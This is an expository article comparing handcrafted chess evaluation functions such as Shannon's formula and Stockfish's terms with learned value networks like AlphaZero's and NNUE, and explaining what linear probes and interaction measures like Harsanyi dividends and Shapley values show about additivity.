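# Handcrafted evaluation terms and learned value networks: what probing for each term assumes

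## How do a handcrafted evaluation and a value network each score a position?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. In most engines, a search runs through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. An evaluation then scores each position where the search stops, to show which side stands better and by how much. For most of the history of computer chess, engines used a handcrafted evaluation, a formula written by people that adds up named terms such as material (the pieces on each side), mobility (how freely they can move) and king safety. The strongest engines today instead use a value network, which is a neural network, or part of one, that estimates who will win from a position. Its designers do not write any terms into it. Researchers still look for the individual old terms inside these networks and report which ones a network "contains". The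 meaning of such a report depends on how each kind of evaluation produces its score.

### Why a search needs an evaluation

An engine with unlimited time would not need an evaluation. Every game of chess ends, so the engine could follow each line of play to a win, draw or loss and work backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) calculates that a machine examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move this way. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play.

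The search therefore has to stop before the game is decided, and the engine has to score the position it has reached. A static evaluation scores a position without trying any further moves. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses an example to show how much search and evaluation depend on each other. Material is level and White has slightly more space, so a static evaluation gives White a small edge. A search finds that White can sacrifice a bishop next to the black king and then either checkmate or win material by force. The resulting positions are easy to score, and their scores change the evaluation of the original position.

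The rule for carrying scores back is minimax. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will choose the lowest-scoring reply to each move, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. How good this choice is depends on how accurate the nine scores are.

Shannon stressed that a static score is unreliable during an exchange of pieces. Halfway through a queen trade, one side is a queen ahead for a single move, so a piece count at that moment is meaningless. Engines with a handcrafted evaluation therefore keep searching until the position is quiet, meaning no captures are pending, and apply the formula there.

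### Shannon's weighted sum

Shannon's example of an evaluation compares the two sides count by count. With Δ for White's count minus Black's, it comes to this:

score = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 (ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which chess players consider weak. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's value of 200 exceeds the value of everything else combined, so no other gain can outweigh checkmate.

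In a small example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on f6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h6. Black's a-pawn is isolated because there is no Black pawn on the b-file. White has 20 moves if it is White's turn (twelve with the rook, two with the king, six with pawns), and Black has 15 if it is Black's turn (seven with the knight, three with the king, five with pawns). Engines usually give scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so the weights below are Shannon's multiplied by 100.

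| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 500 | +500 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | 300 | −300 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 100 | −100 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −50 | +50 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 15 | 10 | +50 |
| **Total** | | | | **+200** |

This formula puts White two pawns ahead, and the five contributions in the last column add up to the whole score. However, the terms do not correspond to separate objects on the board. Removing Black's a-pawn raises the score to +270, because the pawn was adding 100 centipawns to Black's side for material and 20 for its two legal moves, while subtracting 50 for being isolated.

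Shannon offered the formula as an illustration, and the 0.5 and the 0.1 were rough estimates. The dots at the end stood for many further terms, some of which he listed in an appendix, such as passed pawns, rooks on open files, and attacks on squares next to the king. He wrote that a larger total of pieces means a better position "other things being equal (!)". He said such principles "only have a kind of statistical validity" and thought counterexamples could probably be found to any of them.

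### The terms in Stockfish 8

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine and was for years the leading example of Shannon's approach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives Stockfish's evaluation as v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a long list of feature values for the position s and w is a list of weights. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products. This description leaves out some nonlinear parts of the real formula.

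The features run to a great many small bonuses and penalties. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* speaks of thousands of handcrafted rules and heuristics in engines like this one. The program gathers them under a few headings, and these headings are the evaluation terms that later researchers went looking for in neural networks. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took their list from Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero had played against. The main terms are these:

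| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A set value for each piece, which differs between the middlegame and the endgame |
| Imbalance | The mix of pieces, for example a bonus for having both bishops |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, backward and connected pawns |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces that bear on the squares around the king, and the pawns that shelter it |
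| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack a larger piece, and the like |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a larger bonus the closer they are to promotion |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of a player's own side of the board |

Knights, bishops, rooks and queens also have their own headings, which cover features such as a knight on a well-protected advanced square. For most terms, the program calculates a score for each side and takes the difference. It does this once with middlegame values and once with endgame values, then blends the two results according to how far the game has progressed.

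Stockfish can print each evaluation term separately, so a reader can see where a term such as king safety enters the score. The developer Tomasz Sobczyk attached a printout from a later version to a code change, and Next Chess Move, a site that tests new builds of the engine, reproduces it in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021). In the printout's position, mobility favours White by 0.83 of a pawn on the middlegame scale, while passed pawns count 0.79 against White, material 0.73, threats 0.46 and king safety 0.27. The thirteen middlegame entries add up to within 0.01 of the printed total, −1.03. After the program blended the middlegame and endgame scales and made its last adjustments, the score was −1.00, or one pawn in Black's favour.

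### The value network in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish 8. A single neural network replaces the handcrafted evaluation.

The network's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids, or planes. Twelve planes show where the pieces are, with one plane for each type of piece on each side. The plane for the knights of the player to move, for example, has a 1 on every square where that player has a knight and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record repetitions of the position. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the previous seven, along with seven planes for the side to move, castling rights and move counts. None of these 119 planes measures mobility or king safety.

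The body of the network that McGrath and colleagues studied consists of 20 blocks, one after another. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board, which researchers call activations. With zˡ for the list of activations after block l, the rule is

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹)).

The block copies the activations from the previous block, adds a new computation gˡ, and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The new computation combines each square's numbers with those of the squares around it, so a bishop in one corner can affect the numbers for the opposite corner only after several blocks. ReLU makes the network nonlinear, so the effect of a piece on one square can depend on what stands on another. Without nonlinear steps, 20 blocks of weighted sums would amount to a single weighted sum of the input planes.

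After the last block, the network divides into two branches, or heads. The policy head outputs a probability for each possible move, which the search uses to decide which moves to explore. The value head outputs one number v between −1 and 1. Its final operation is tanh, a function that maps any number into that range.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (z − v)², where z is the result of the self-play game that the position came from (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). This result is the only target for the value output. Training also fits the policy head to the move probabilities that the search produced, which influences the value output because both heads share the 20 blocks. Neither target includes an evaluation term.

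The output v therefore estimates the expected result and is not measured in centipawns. A value of 0.2 could mean a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, or a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of drawing. Shannon had noted that an exact evaluation would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. AlphaZero is trained on those three values, but its output falls between them because it cannot determine the result with certainty.

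Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero uses nonlinear function approximation where typical chess programs use linear function approximation, which gives it "a much more powerful representation" but risks spurious errors. They suggest that their search copes with these errors because it averages over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error back to the move being considered. "Linear" here means linear in the handcrafted features. A mobility count is already a complicated function of where the pieces stand, and only the last step, from the features to the score, is a weighted sum. AlphaZero's network has no list of features to weight and sum in this way, unless training happens to produce one.

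Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the AlphaZero method, now uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a version that has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a unit of input. Its value head also learns from the final results of games.

### NNUE and the end of the handcrafted evaluation

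Stockfish's learned evaluation is a network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which was adapted from shogi, or Japanese chess. The network is small, with four layers, of which the input layer is by far the largest. A move changes the squares of only a few pieces, so the program can update its earlier calculation for those pieces instead of starting again, which Lichess called the main innovation. NNUE can therefore run on an ordinary processor inside a fast search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so, unlike AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict an engine's scores rather than the results of games.

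NNUE entered Stockfish on 6 August 2020. Later that month, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers made a hybrid of the network and the handcrafted formula the default. Stockfish 12 followed in September. Stockfish's release notes report that it won at least ten game pairs against version 11 for each one it lost, and credit this to NNUE and the tuning that went with it. For a while Stockfish contained both evaluations, and they could disagree badly. The Next Chess Move printout that gave −1.00 for the handcrafted formula gave +1.54 for NNUE in the same position, so one evaluation had Black a pawn ahead and the other had White a pawn and a half ahead. The network's output also has nothing that corresponds to the thirteen lines of terms. Its score splits into two parts, labelled "material" and "positional", and the layers produce the positional part as a single figure.

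Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in 2023. Later source code still includes a simple material count alongside the networks, but not king safety, threats, space or the other handcrafted terms.

### What a probe is

Researchers still use the handcrafted terms to describe what networks represent. To find out whether a network carries information about mobility, for example, a researcher collects many positions and uses Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation function to calculate the mobility score of each. The researcher then runs the network on the same positions, records the activations at some layer, and fits a small model, called a probe, to predict the mobility score from those activations. If the probe also predicts well on positions it wasn't fitted on, the researcher concludes that the layer carries information about mobility. McGrath and colleagues fitted their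 probes for terms like this one on 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on 30,000 others, and found many of the terms in AlphaZero's network by this standard.

The researcher adds the probe, and the network plays chess the same way without it. The probe can only find information that is already in the board position. The placement of the pieces determines the mobility score, so the input planes already contain that information, and later layers can only change how easily a simple model can extract it.

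Shannon's formula and, for the most part, Stockfish 8 calculate mobility, weight it and add it to the rest of the score. A value network's design has no separate term for mobility and no step that adds it to king safety. If the network never forms these terms and adds them, what does finding one of them show?

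## Was the handcrafted evaluation ever a plain weighted sum?

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation was only partly a weighted sum. It added its terms together, but some terms were nonlinear, and the program adjusted the total by factors that depended on the rest of the position. The formula therefore differs from a value network only in degree. The nonlinear parts also affect probing, because researchers use this formula to compute the values they look for in networks.

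The Linux distribution Debian archives the source code of Stockfish 12 (2020), which still contains the whole handcrafted evaluation. Its constants differ from those of Stockfish 8, which McGrath and colleagues used for their labels, but the overall design is similar. A pawn is worth a little over 200 of the code's internal units.

### Two totals and a blend

Like Stockfish 8, the program calculates one total with middlegame values, M, and one with endgame values, E. Apart from rounding and a small bonus for the side to move, the score is then

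score = p·M + (1 − p)·s·E.

Here p is the game phase, which runs from 1 in the middlegame to 0 in the endgame. The scale factor s reduces endgame advantages that are hard to convert into a win. A 2022 version of Stockfish's *material.cpp* calculates p from the total value of both sides' knights, bishops, rooks and queens, so p falls in proportion as players exchange these pieces.

Because p multiplies every middlegame value, the weight of each term depends on how many pieces are left. A rook that can reach seven squares gets 31 units for mobility in the middlegame, 121 in the endgame, and 76 halfway between. If the players exchange queens at that halfway point, the rook gets more than 76, even if it still reaches the same seven squares.

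The mobility bonus isn't proportional to the number of squares either. In the middlegame, a rook's first available square adds 40 units and its ninth adds nothing. Shannon's formula, by contrast, added a tenth of a pawn for every legal move.

### Material imbalance

Chess players learn early to add up material using fixed values, such as three pawns for a bishop. *Stockfish – material balance/imbalance evaluation*, a post on the programmers' forum TalkChess, points out that such a sum cannot express the value of the bishop pair. Two bishops are generally worth more than twice one bishop, because together they cover squares of both colours. The post therefore allows second-degree terms, which are products of two piece counts.

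Stockfish calculates one such polynomial for each side:

I = Σᵢ nᵢ (Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ nⱼ + Σⱼ<ᵢ bᵢⱼ mⱼ).

The n's are the side's own piece counts and the m's are the opponent's. The bishop pair has its own count, which is 1 for a side with two bishops and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts Black's result from White's and divides by 16.

The constant for the bishop pair is 1,419 in the middlegame, which comes to about 89 units, or a little under half a pawn. The constant for a knight and a pawn of the same side is 249, so each pawn adds about 16 units to the value of each of its side's knights, and eight pawns add about 125. The constant for two rooks of the same side is −246. The first rook loses about 15 units from its normal value and the second about 46, because the formula squares the number of rooks.

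### King danger

The king safety term is more strongly nonlinear. The program first calculates a number called king danger. It adds 1,084 if the enemy has a safe rook check, meaning a check from a square where the rook is not simply lost, and 792 for a safe knight check. It also adds 185 for each weakly defended square around the king and subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen.

Another part of king danger is already a product. The program multiplies the number of attacking pieces by the sum of their weights, which are 81 for a knight and 44 for a rook. A knight alone adds 81 and a rook alone adds 44, but the two together add 2 × (81 + 44) = 250, twice the sum of their separate effects. The program also adds the enemy's lead in middlegame mobility to king danger, so mobility enters the score twice, as a term of its own and as part of king safety.

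If king danger exceeds 100, the program subtracts its square divided by 4,096 from the middlegame score, and king danger divided by 16 from the endgame score. In units, the penalties are as follows:

| King danger | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 512 | 64 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 64 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 128 |

Doubling king danger from 1,024 to 2,048 quadruples the middlegame penalty, from a little more than one pawn to about five, but only doubles the endgame penalty.

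Squaring king danger also makes the penalty for two attacking chances together larger than the sum of their separate penalties. If everything else in the king-danger calculation comes to zero, a safe rook check alone lowers the defender's middlegame score by 286 units and a safe knight check alone lowers it by 153, for a total of 439. Both together lower it by 859. The other 420 units come from the combination, and no rule assigns them to the rook or to the knight.

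Stockfish's developers relied on this effect. In *Dev Builds » 20180730-0626*, Nicolet (2018) added a measure of enemy pressure near the king and explained that the quadratic formula would make it interact with the checks and pins already counted. According to Next Chess Move's *Raise kingDanger threshold and adjust constant term*, the developers wanted a penalty that grows rapidly in the middlegame and more slowly in the endgame. The formula did the opposite for values below 256, so they raised the threshold for applying it.

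Other versions and engines had similar rules. Nicolet (2016) replaced a lookup table for king danger with a simpler nonlinear calculation a few weeks before the release of Stockfish 8 (*Dev Builds » 20160916-0630*). The programmer niel5946 found that the engine Ethereal, like Stockfish, squares its king safety count for the middlegame (*Question about king safety scaling*).

### Adjustments to the total

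After adding up the terms, Stockfish 12 adjusts the total according to how winnable the position looks. Pawns, passed pawns and pawns on both sides of the board raise the leading side's endgame advantage, while a constant of −110 lowers it. With three pawns left on one side of the board and none of the other conditions met, the adjustment takes up to 74 units off the lead, but it never gives the lead to the other side. The program prints the adjustment as one of thirteen terms, alongside mobility and king safety, but has to add up the other twelve first because the adjustment depends on which side is ahead.

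The scale factor s has a larger effect. Suppose each side has a king, one bishop and some pawns. White has four pawns, one of them passed, and is ahead by 200 units, or about one pawn. If the bishops move on squares of the same colour, s is 1 and White keeps the full 200. If they move on opposite colours, such endings are often drawn, and the code sets s to (18 + 4)/64, or about 0.34, which reduces White's lead to 69 units. Having bishops on opposite colours therefore cuts the contribution of every term by about two-thirds, including terms unrelated to bishops.

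In the extreme case, a side with a king and bishop against a bare king gets a scale factor of zero. The material term still counts a whole bishop, but the program correctly scores the position as a draw. As a shortcut, the program also skips mobility, king safety and the remaining terms when material and pawn structure alone put one side roughly seven pawns ahead.

### A sum over terms is not a sum over pieces

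Even a formula that only added its terms would not be a sum over pieces. Shannon's formula has no squared terms or scale factors, but in its mobility term the effect of one piece can depend on where another stands. For example, a white rook on d1 with an empty file ahead of it can move to seven squares on that file. Adding a white pawn on d3 removes six of those moves, and adding one on d5 instead removes four. Adding both removes six rather than ten, because the pawn on d3 already blocks the way to d5.

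Threats involve still more pieces. In Stockfish 12, a white rook that attacks an undefended black knight earns 37 middlegame units for the attack and 69 because the knight has no defender. Both bonuses disappear if either piece is removed or if a black pawn defends the knight. These 106 units therefore depend jointly on three pieces, and on the squares between the rook and the knight being empty.

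Stockfish's material term is closer to a sum over pieces. The program adds up a value for each piece based on its type and square, and only the blend between middlegame and endgame makes one piece's contribution depend on the others. The space term is much further from a plain sum. The program counts the squares in the centre of a side's own half that hold none of its pawns and that no enemy pawn attacks. A square counts twice if it also lies close behind one of the side's own pawns and no enemy piece attacks it. The program then multiplies the count by the square of a number based on how many pieces and pawns the side has left. With a count of ten and no blocked pawns, a side with all sixteen pieces and pawns gets 105 units, while a side with twelve gets 50.

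A claim that an evaluation is additive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, because the same formula can be nearly additive in its printed terms but far from additive in the pieces on the board.

### Samuel's signature tables

Programmers knew the limits of a weighted sum long before neural networks replaced handcrafted evaluations. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, an early example of machine learning, first used a weighted sum of board measurements and learned the weights. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel listed the assumption of linearity among the program's "most glaring defects". He could add terms for pairs of measurements, but there were very many pairs, and he thought larger combinations mattered too.

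His alternative was the signature table, an idea he credited to Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. In the early version, the program reduced each measurement to −1, 0 or +1, depending on which side was ahead in that respect. Five measurements then have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. A table holds a separate value for each combination, so the five measurements in a table can interact in any way. Control of the back row, for example, can be worth a lot in one combination and little in another.

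The first version added the values from eight such tables, so measurements in different tables could not interact. Samuel later arranged the tables in three levels. Nine tables each combined three measurements, three more tables combined their outputs, and a final table produced the score.

Samuel compared this arrangement with the weighted sum, using the same 27 measurements for both. The program learned from recorded games between strong players. For each position, Samuel counted the available moves that the program rated below the move in the book (L) and those it rated equal or higher (H), and calculated

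C = (L − H)/(L + H).

The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the signature tables kept improving and reached 0.48 after about 175,000. These scores mean that the weighted sum rated 63% of the alternatives below the book move, and the tables rated 74% below it.

Part of this gap comes from how Samuel set the weights, not from interactions. He set each weight from that measurement's own record of predicting book moves, without regard to the others, so if two measurements largely overlapped, the sum counted the same advantage twice. A joint fit of all 27 weights might have done better than 0.26, so his figures show that the tables beat his weighted sum, but not that they would beat the best one.

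### Berliner's changing weights

Hans Berliner met the same problem in backgammon, where the dice make deep search impractical and a program depends heavily on its evaluation. His program started with a single weighted sum, and he later gave each class of position its own evaluation (Berliner 1977, *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*). This improved its play but caused trouble at the boundaries between classes.

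*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) uses a chess example to explain the trouble with a weighted sum. A king belongs in a safe corner in the middlegame and in the centre in the endgame, but a weighted sum can give a central king only one value, which is at best an average over both phases. Using a separate formula for each phase fixes this, but the score then jumps when the program switches formulas. If White's king is in the corner and exchanging one more piece would turn the position into an "endgame", the program may make a bad move to avoid the exchange. Berliner called this the blemish effect.

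His solution, which Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, set out first, was a sum with weights that change gradually:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ.

The F's are functions of features of the position. The A's, which he called application coefficients, vary slowly from move to move. He found that a game might need dozens of features but only about six application coefficients. For chess he suggested the stage of the game, how far ahead the leading side is, and how easy the position is to win. Stockfish's game phase p and scale factor s serve as the first and third of these.

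He preferred coefficients that change slowly because multiplying features freely is risky. If two features each range from 0 to 50, their product ranges from 0 to 2,500, and a program may maximize that product at the expense of everything else.

The version of the program before this method scored 45% on problems from a backgammon textbook, and a later version with it scored 66%. The later version also had eight more months of work, including new knowledge about the game, so the gain can't be attributed to the changing weights alone. Berliner wrote that Samuel's program had not improved when it used nonlinear terms, and suspected that the blemish effect was the cause, since the signature tables cut smooth measurements into a few steps. Samuel's own figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the program had not improved, at least for agreement with book moves.

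### Correlated features and conjunctions in Othello

In Othello, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan turned to the overlap between features that Samuel's separately chosen weights had ignored. Their method, in *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988), uses Bayesian learning to estimate the probability of winning directly. It collects the feature values of won positions and of lost positions, and describes each group by its average values μ and its covariances Σ, which record how the features vary together. If both groups follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the log-odds of winning for a position with features x are

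½(x − μ_L)ᵀ Σ_L⁻¹ (x − μ_L) − ½(x − μ_W)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (x − μ_W) + constant,

where W stands for won positions and L for lost ones. Multiplied out, this contains products of features.

Features can be correlated without interacting. If they are correlated in the same way in won and lost positions, the products in the formula cancel, leaving a weighted sum whose weights have to account for the overlap. If the correlations differ between won and lost positions, the products remain, and no weighted sum of the original features gives the right odds.

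Another Othello program, Logistello, beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. In *A Generalized Linear Evaluation Model* (2002), Logistello's programmer, Buro, started from the classic weighted sum of features but changed what counts as a feature. His method, first published in 1998, combines simple yes-or-no facts about the board into conjunctions, each true only when all its facts are true. Each conjunction has its own weight, learned from example positions.

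In chess, x₁ could be 1 when a white rook stands on the seventh rank, and x₂ could be 1 when the black king stands on the eighth, where such a rook can confine it. With their conjunction, the evaluation is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂.

The last weight applies only when both facts hold, which a sum of the two separate facts cannot express. The formula is still a weighted sum of three features, but it is not additive in the two facts. With enough conjunctions, such a sum can represent any function of the simple facts. Similarly, Silver and colleagues' description of Stockfish as linear in its features is close to true if a squared king-danger count is treated as a feature.

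### What the labels measure

When McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for a Stockfish term, they used White's score minus Black's, adjusted for the phase of the game. Their label for mobility therefore has the form

p·(middlegame mobility) + (1 − p)·(endgame mobility).

This is a nonlinear function of the board because each mobility score depends on which pieces block which lines, and p depends on how much material is left. Two positions with the same available squares can have different labels if the players have exchanged queens in only one of them.

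A linear probe is linear only in the network's activations. If it predicts king safety well, a weighted sum of activations closely matches a quantity that Stockfish calculates with products and a nonlinear transformation. The probe can only weight and add, so the network's own layers must do most of the nonlinear computation. The probe's success does not show that the network follows Stockfish's steps, because a different calculation can give similar values on the test positions.

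A low probe score is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish's threats term combines the presence of various threats with a judgement of how much each is worth. A network could represent every attacked piece and still give a low probe score because it weighs the attacks differently from Stockfish. Simpler concepts can therefore be more informative. McGrath and colleagues also wrote 116 concepts of their own, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A probe for that concept does not depend on how many pawns Stockfish's developers thought the threat was worth.

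## When is a function additive, and how are interactions measured?

A function is additive if it equals a constant plus a sum of parts that each depend on a single input:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each part of an additive function can have any shape, so the function doesn't have to be linear. Stockfish's mobility bonus for a rook flattens out as the number of available squares grows, and it could still be one part of an additive function. The definition only excludes parts that depend on two or more inputs.

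Whether an evaluation is additive depends on what counts as an input, as Stockfish's formula showed. It also depends on the scale of the output, such as centipawns or win probability, and on which positions the equation has to hold for.

### The two-way contrast

The simplest measure of the interaction between two inputs compares four values of the function:

f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0).

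Here 0 means an input is absent or has a reference value. If f is additive, this contrast is zero for every a and b. The inputs can be pieces, evaluation terms or components inside a network.

The bishop pair is a good example. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated its value from nearly 300,000 games between players rated 2300 or higher, by comparing how well players did with different combinations of pieces. The pair was worth half a pawn on average, on top of the value of the two bishops. Suppose that one bishop adds 3.3 pawns to White's score and two bishops add 7.1. The contrast is then

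7.1 − 3.3 − 3.3 + 0 = 0.5.

With these numbers, the value of "one bishop" is ambiguous. Adding a bishop to a board without one raises the score by 3.3 pawns, but removing either bishop from a board with two lowers it by 3.8. The two removal effects add up to 7.6 pawns, more than the bishops are worth together, because each effect includes the whole half-pawn bonus.

The contrast can depend on the rest of the board. Kaufman found that the bishop pair is worth less than half a pawn when most of the pawns are on the board, and more than half a pawn once half of them are gone. The bishops therefore interact with the pawns as well as with each other, and measuring that dependence takes more than four values.

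### Harsanyi dividends

The economist John Harsanyi introduced a general version of the contrast in 1959, for games in which groups of players earn money by cooperating. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, explains that each group gets a "dividend", which is what the group earns minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For chess, let f(S) be the score when only the pieces in the set S are on the board, along with the kings. The dividend of S is then

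I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} f(T),

where |S| is the number of pieces in S. The sum runs over every subset of S, with alternating signs. For two pieces it is the two-way contrast.

Stockfish 12's threats term gives an example with three pieces. A white rook that attacks an undefended black knight earns 106 units in the middlegame, and a black pawn that defends the knight cancels the bonus. Counting only this bonus, the dividends are as follows:

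| Pieces on the board | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Rook and knight | 106 | +106 |
| Rook and pawn | 0 | 0 |
| Knight and pawn | 0 | 0 |
| Rook, knight and pawn | 0 | −106 |

With all three pieces on the board, the score is zero because the positive interaction between the rook and knight cancels an equally large negative interaction among all three.

### Shapley values

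A position with many pieces has far too many dividends for anyone to read, so researchers often reduce them to one number per piece. The usual method is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which divides each dividend equally among the pieces involved:

φᵢ = Σ_{S∋i} I(S)/|S|.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the Shapley value as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". If chess pieces are placed on the board one at a time in random order, a piece's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added. In the bishop example, whichever bishop comes first adds 3.3 pawns and the other adds 3.8, so each has a Shapley value of 3.55.

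Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call the three possible answers the pure, partial and full effects:

| Effect of one bishop | Each bishop | Both added up |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: added when the other is absent | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Partial: Shapley value | 3.55 | 7.1 |
| Full: removed when the other is present | 3.8 | 7.6 |

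Only the Shapley values add up to the real total, but Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full position and the empty one, whether or not the pieces interact. The sum is therefore no evidence that the evaluation is additive. These Shapley values would be the same if each bishop were worth 3.55 pawns on its own and there were no bonus for the pair.

In the threats example, the rook and the knight each have a Shapley value of 106/2 − 106/3, or about +18 units, and the pawn has about −35. But removing the rook changes nothing when the pawn defends the knight. The rook's 18 units come from a different position, in which the pawn is missing.

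Spinnato (2025) gives the same warning about Shapley values estimated for pieces from real engine evaluations, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. Removing pieces also creates illegal positions, such as ones where the side not to move is in check. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side, and counts the position as a draw if it is still illegal. Engines can't evaluate a board without a king, so the kings stay on the board and get no Shapley value.

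### The output scale

The chess site Lichess converts Stockfish's centipawn score s into a probability of winning with the formula

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368 s)).

Suppose White has two separate advantages, each worth 300 centipawns, and the centipawn score adds them. Starting from an equal position, either advantage alone raises White's win probability from 0.50 to 0.75, and both together raise it to 0.90. The two-way contrast is therefore 0 in centipawns but 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.50 = −0.10 in win probability, for the same position and engine.

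Psychologists know this problem from memory experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that an interaction in the probability of a correct response means little until we specify how that probability relates to the underlying quantity of interest. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which well-studied and badly studied words lose the same amount of recall probability over two days. On a plausible scale of "information in memory", the same data show that forgetting depends on how well people learned the words, although the equal losses in probability suggest that it doesn't.

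Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if rescaling the scores without changing their order can make it disappear. The −0.10 above is removable because the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are proportional to centipawns, so the two advantages add on that scale. Crossover interactions are not removable. In Berliner's example, moving the king from the corner to the centre lowers the score in the middlegame and raises it in the endgame. Any order-preserving scale keeps that fall and that rise, so the move can never have the same effect in both phases.

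An interaction that is removable on its own may not be removable in the evaluation as a whole. A scale that turned 3.3 pawns into 3.55 and left 7.1 unchanged would remove the interaction between the bishops. But suppose a knight is also worth 3.3 pawns, and a bishop and knight together are worth 6.6. The new scale would have to give 6.6 and 7.1 the same value to make both pairs additive, and an order-preserving scale can't do that.

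Using log-odds doesn't guarantee an additive result either. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) calculated dividends for stones on this scale, using the value network of the Go engine KataGo. When they removed many more stones of one colour than of the other, the network's log-odds levelled off, which created interactions among large groups of stones. They attribute the levelling off to the network's training, since real games nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones. Correcting for the average effect of the imbalance made these interactions much weaker.

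### A weight of zero

Researchers can also measure additivity by fitting the best additive function to the original function's values on a set of positions and checking how much of the variation it explains. The result depends heavily on which positions they include.

Let A be +1 in the middlegame and −1 in the endgame, and let B be +1 if White's king is in the corner and −1 if it is in the centre. A simple version of Berliner's example is then v = AB, which is +1 when the king is in the right place and −1 when it isn't. Suppose that A and B vary independently and that each value is equally likely. The best additive fit minimises the average of

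(AB − c − αA − βB)².

The solution is c = α = β = 0. A corner king is good in half of the positions and equally bad in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The additive fit explains none of the variation in v, yet changing either input always changes v by 2, so a zero weight does not show that a function ignores an input.

If 90% of the positions come from the middlegame, the best additive fit becomes v ≈ 0.8B and explains 64% of the variation. If all the positions do, v equals B and is perfectly additive. The function is the same in all three cases. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that, in general, a product of two inputs is a pure interaction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average of zero.

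An additive function can also fit an evaluation well even when the evaluation contains a strong interaction. For example, an evaluation might be 1 when a white rook is on the seventh rank and the black king is on the eighth, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the best additive fit gives 0.75 when both facts hold, 0.25 when one holds and −0.25 when neither does. This fit explains two-thirds of the variation, but the Harsanyi dividends assign the whole effect to the interaction because neither fact alone changes the evaluation.

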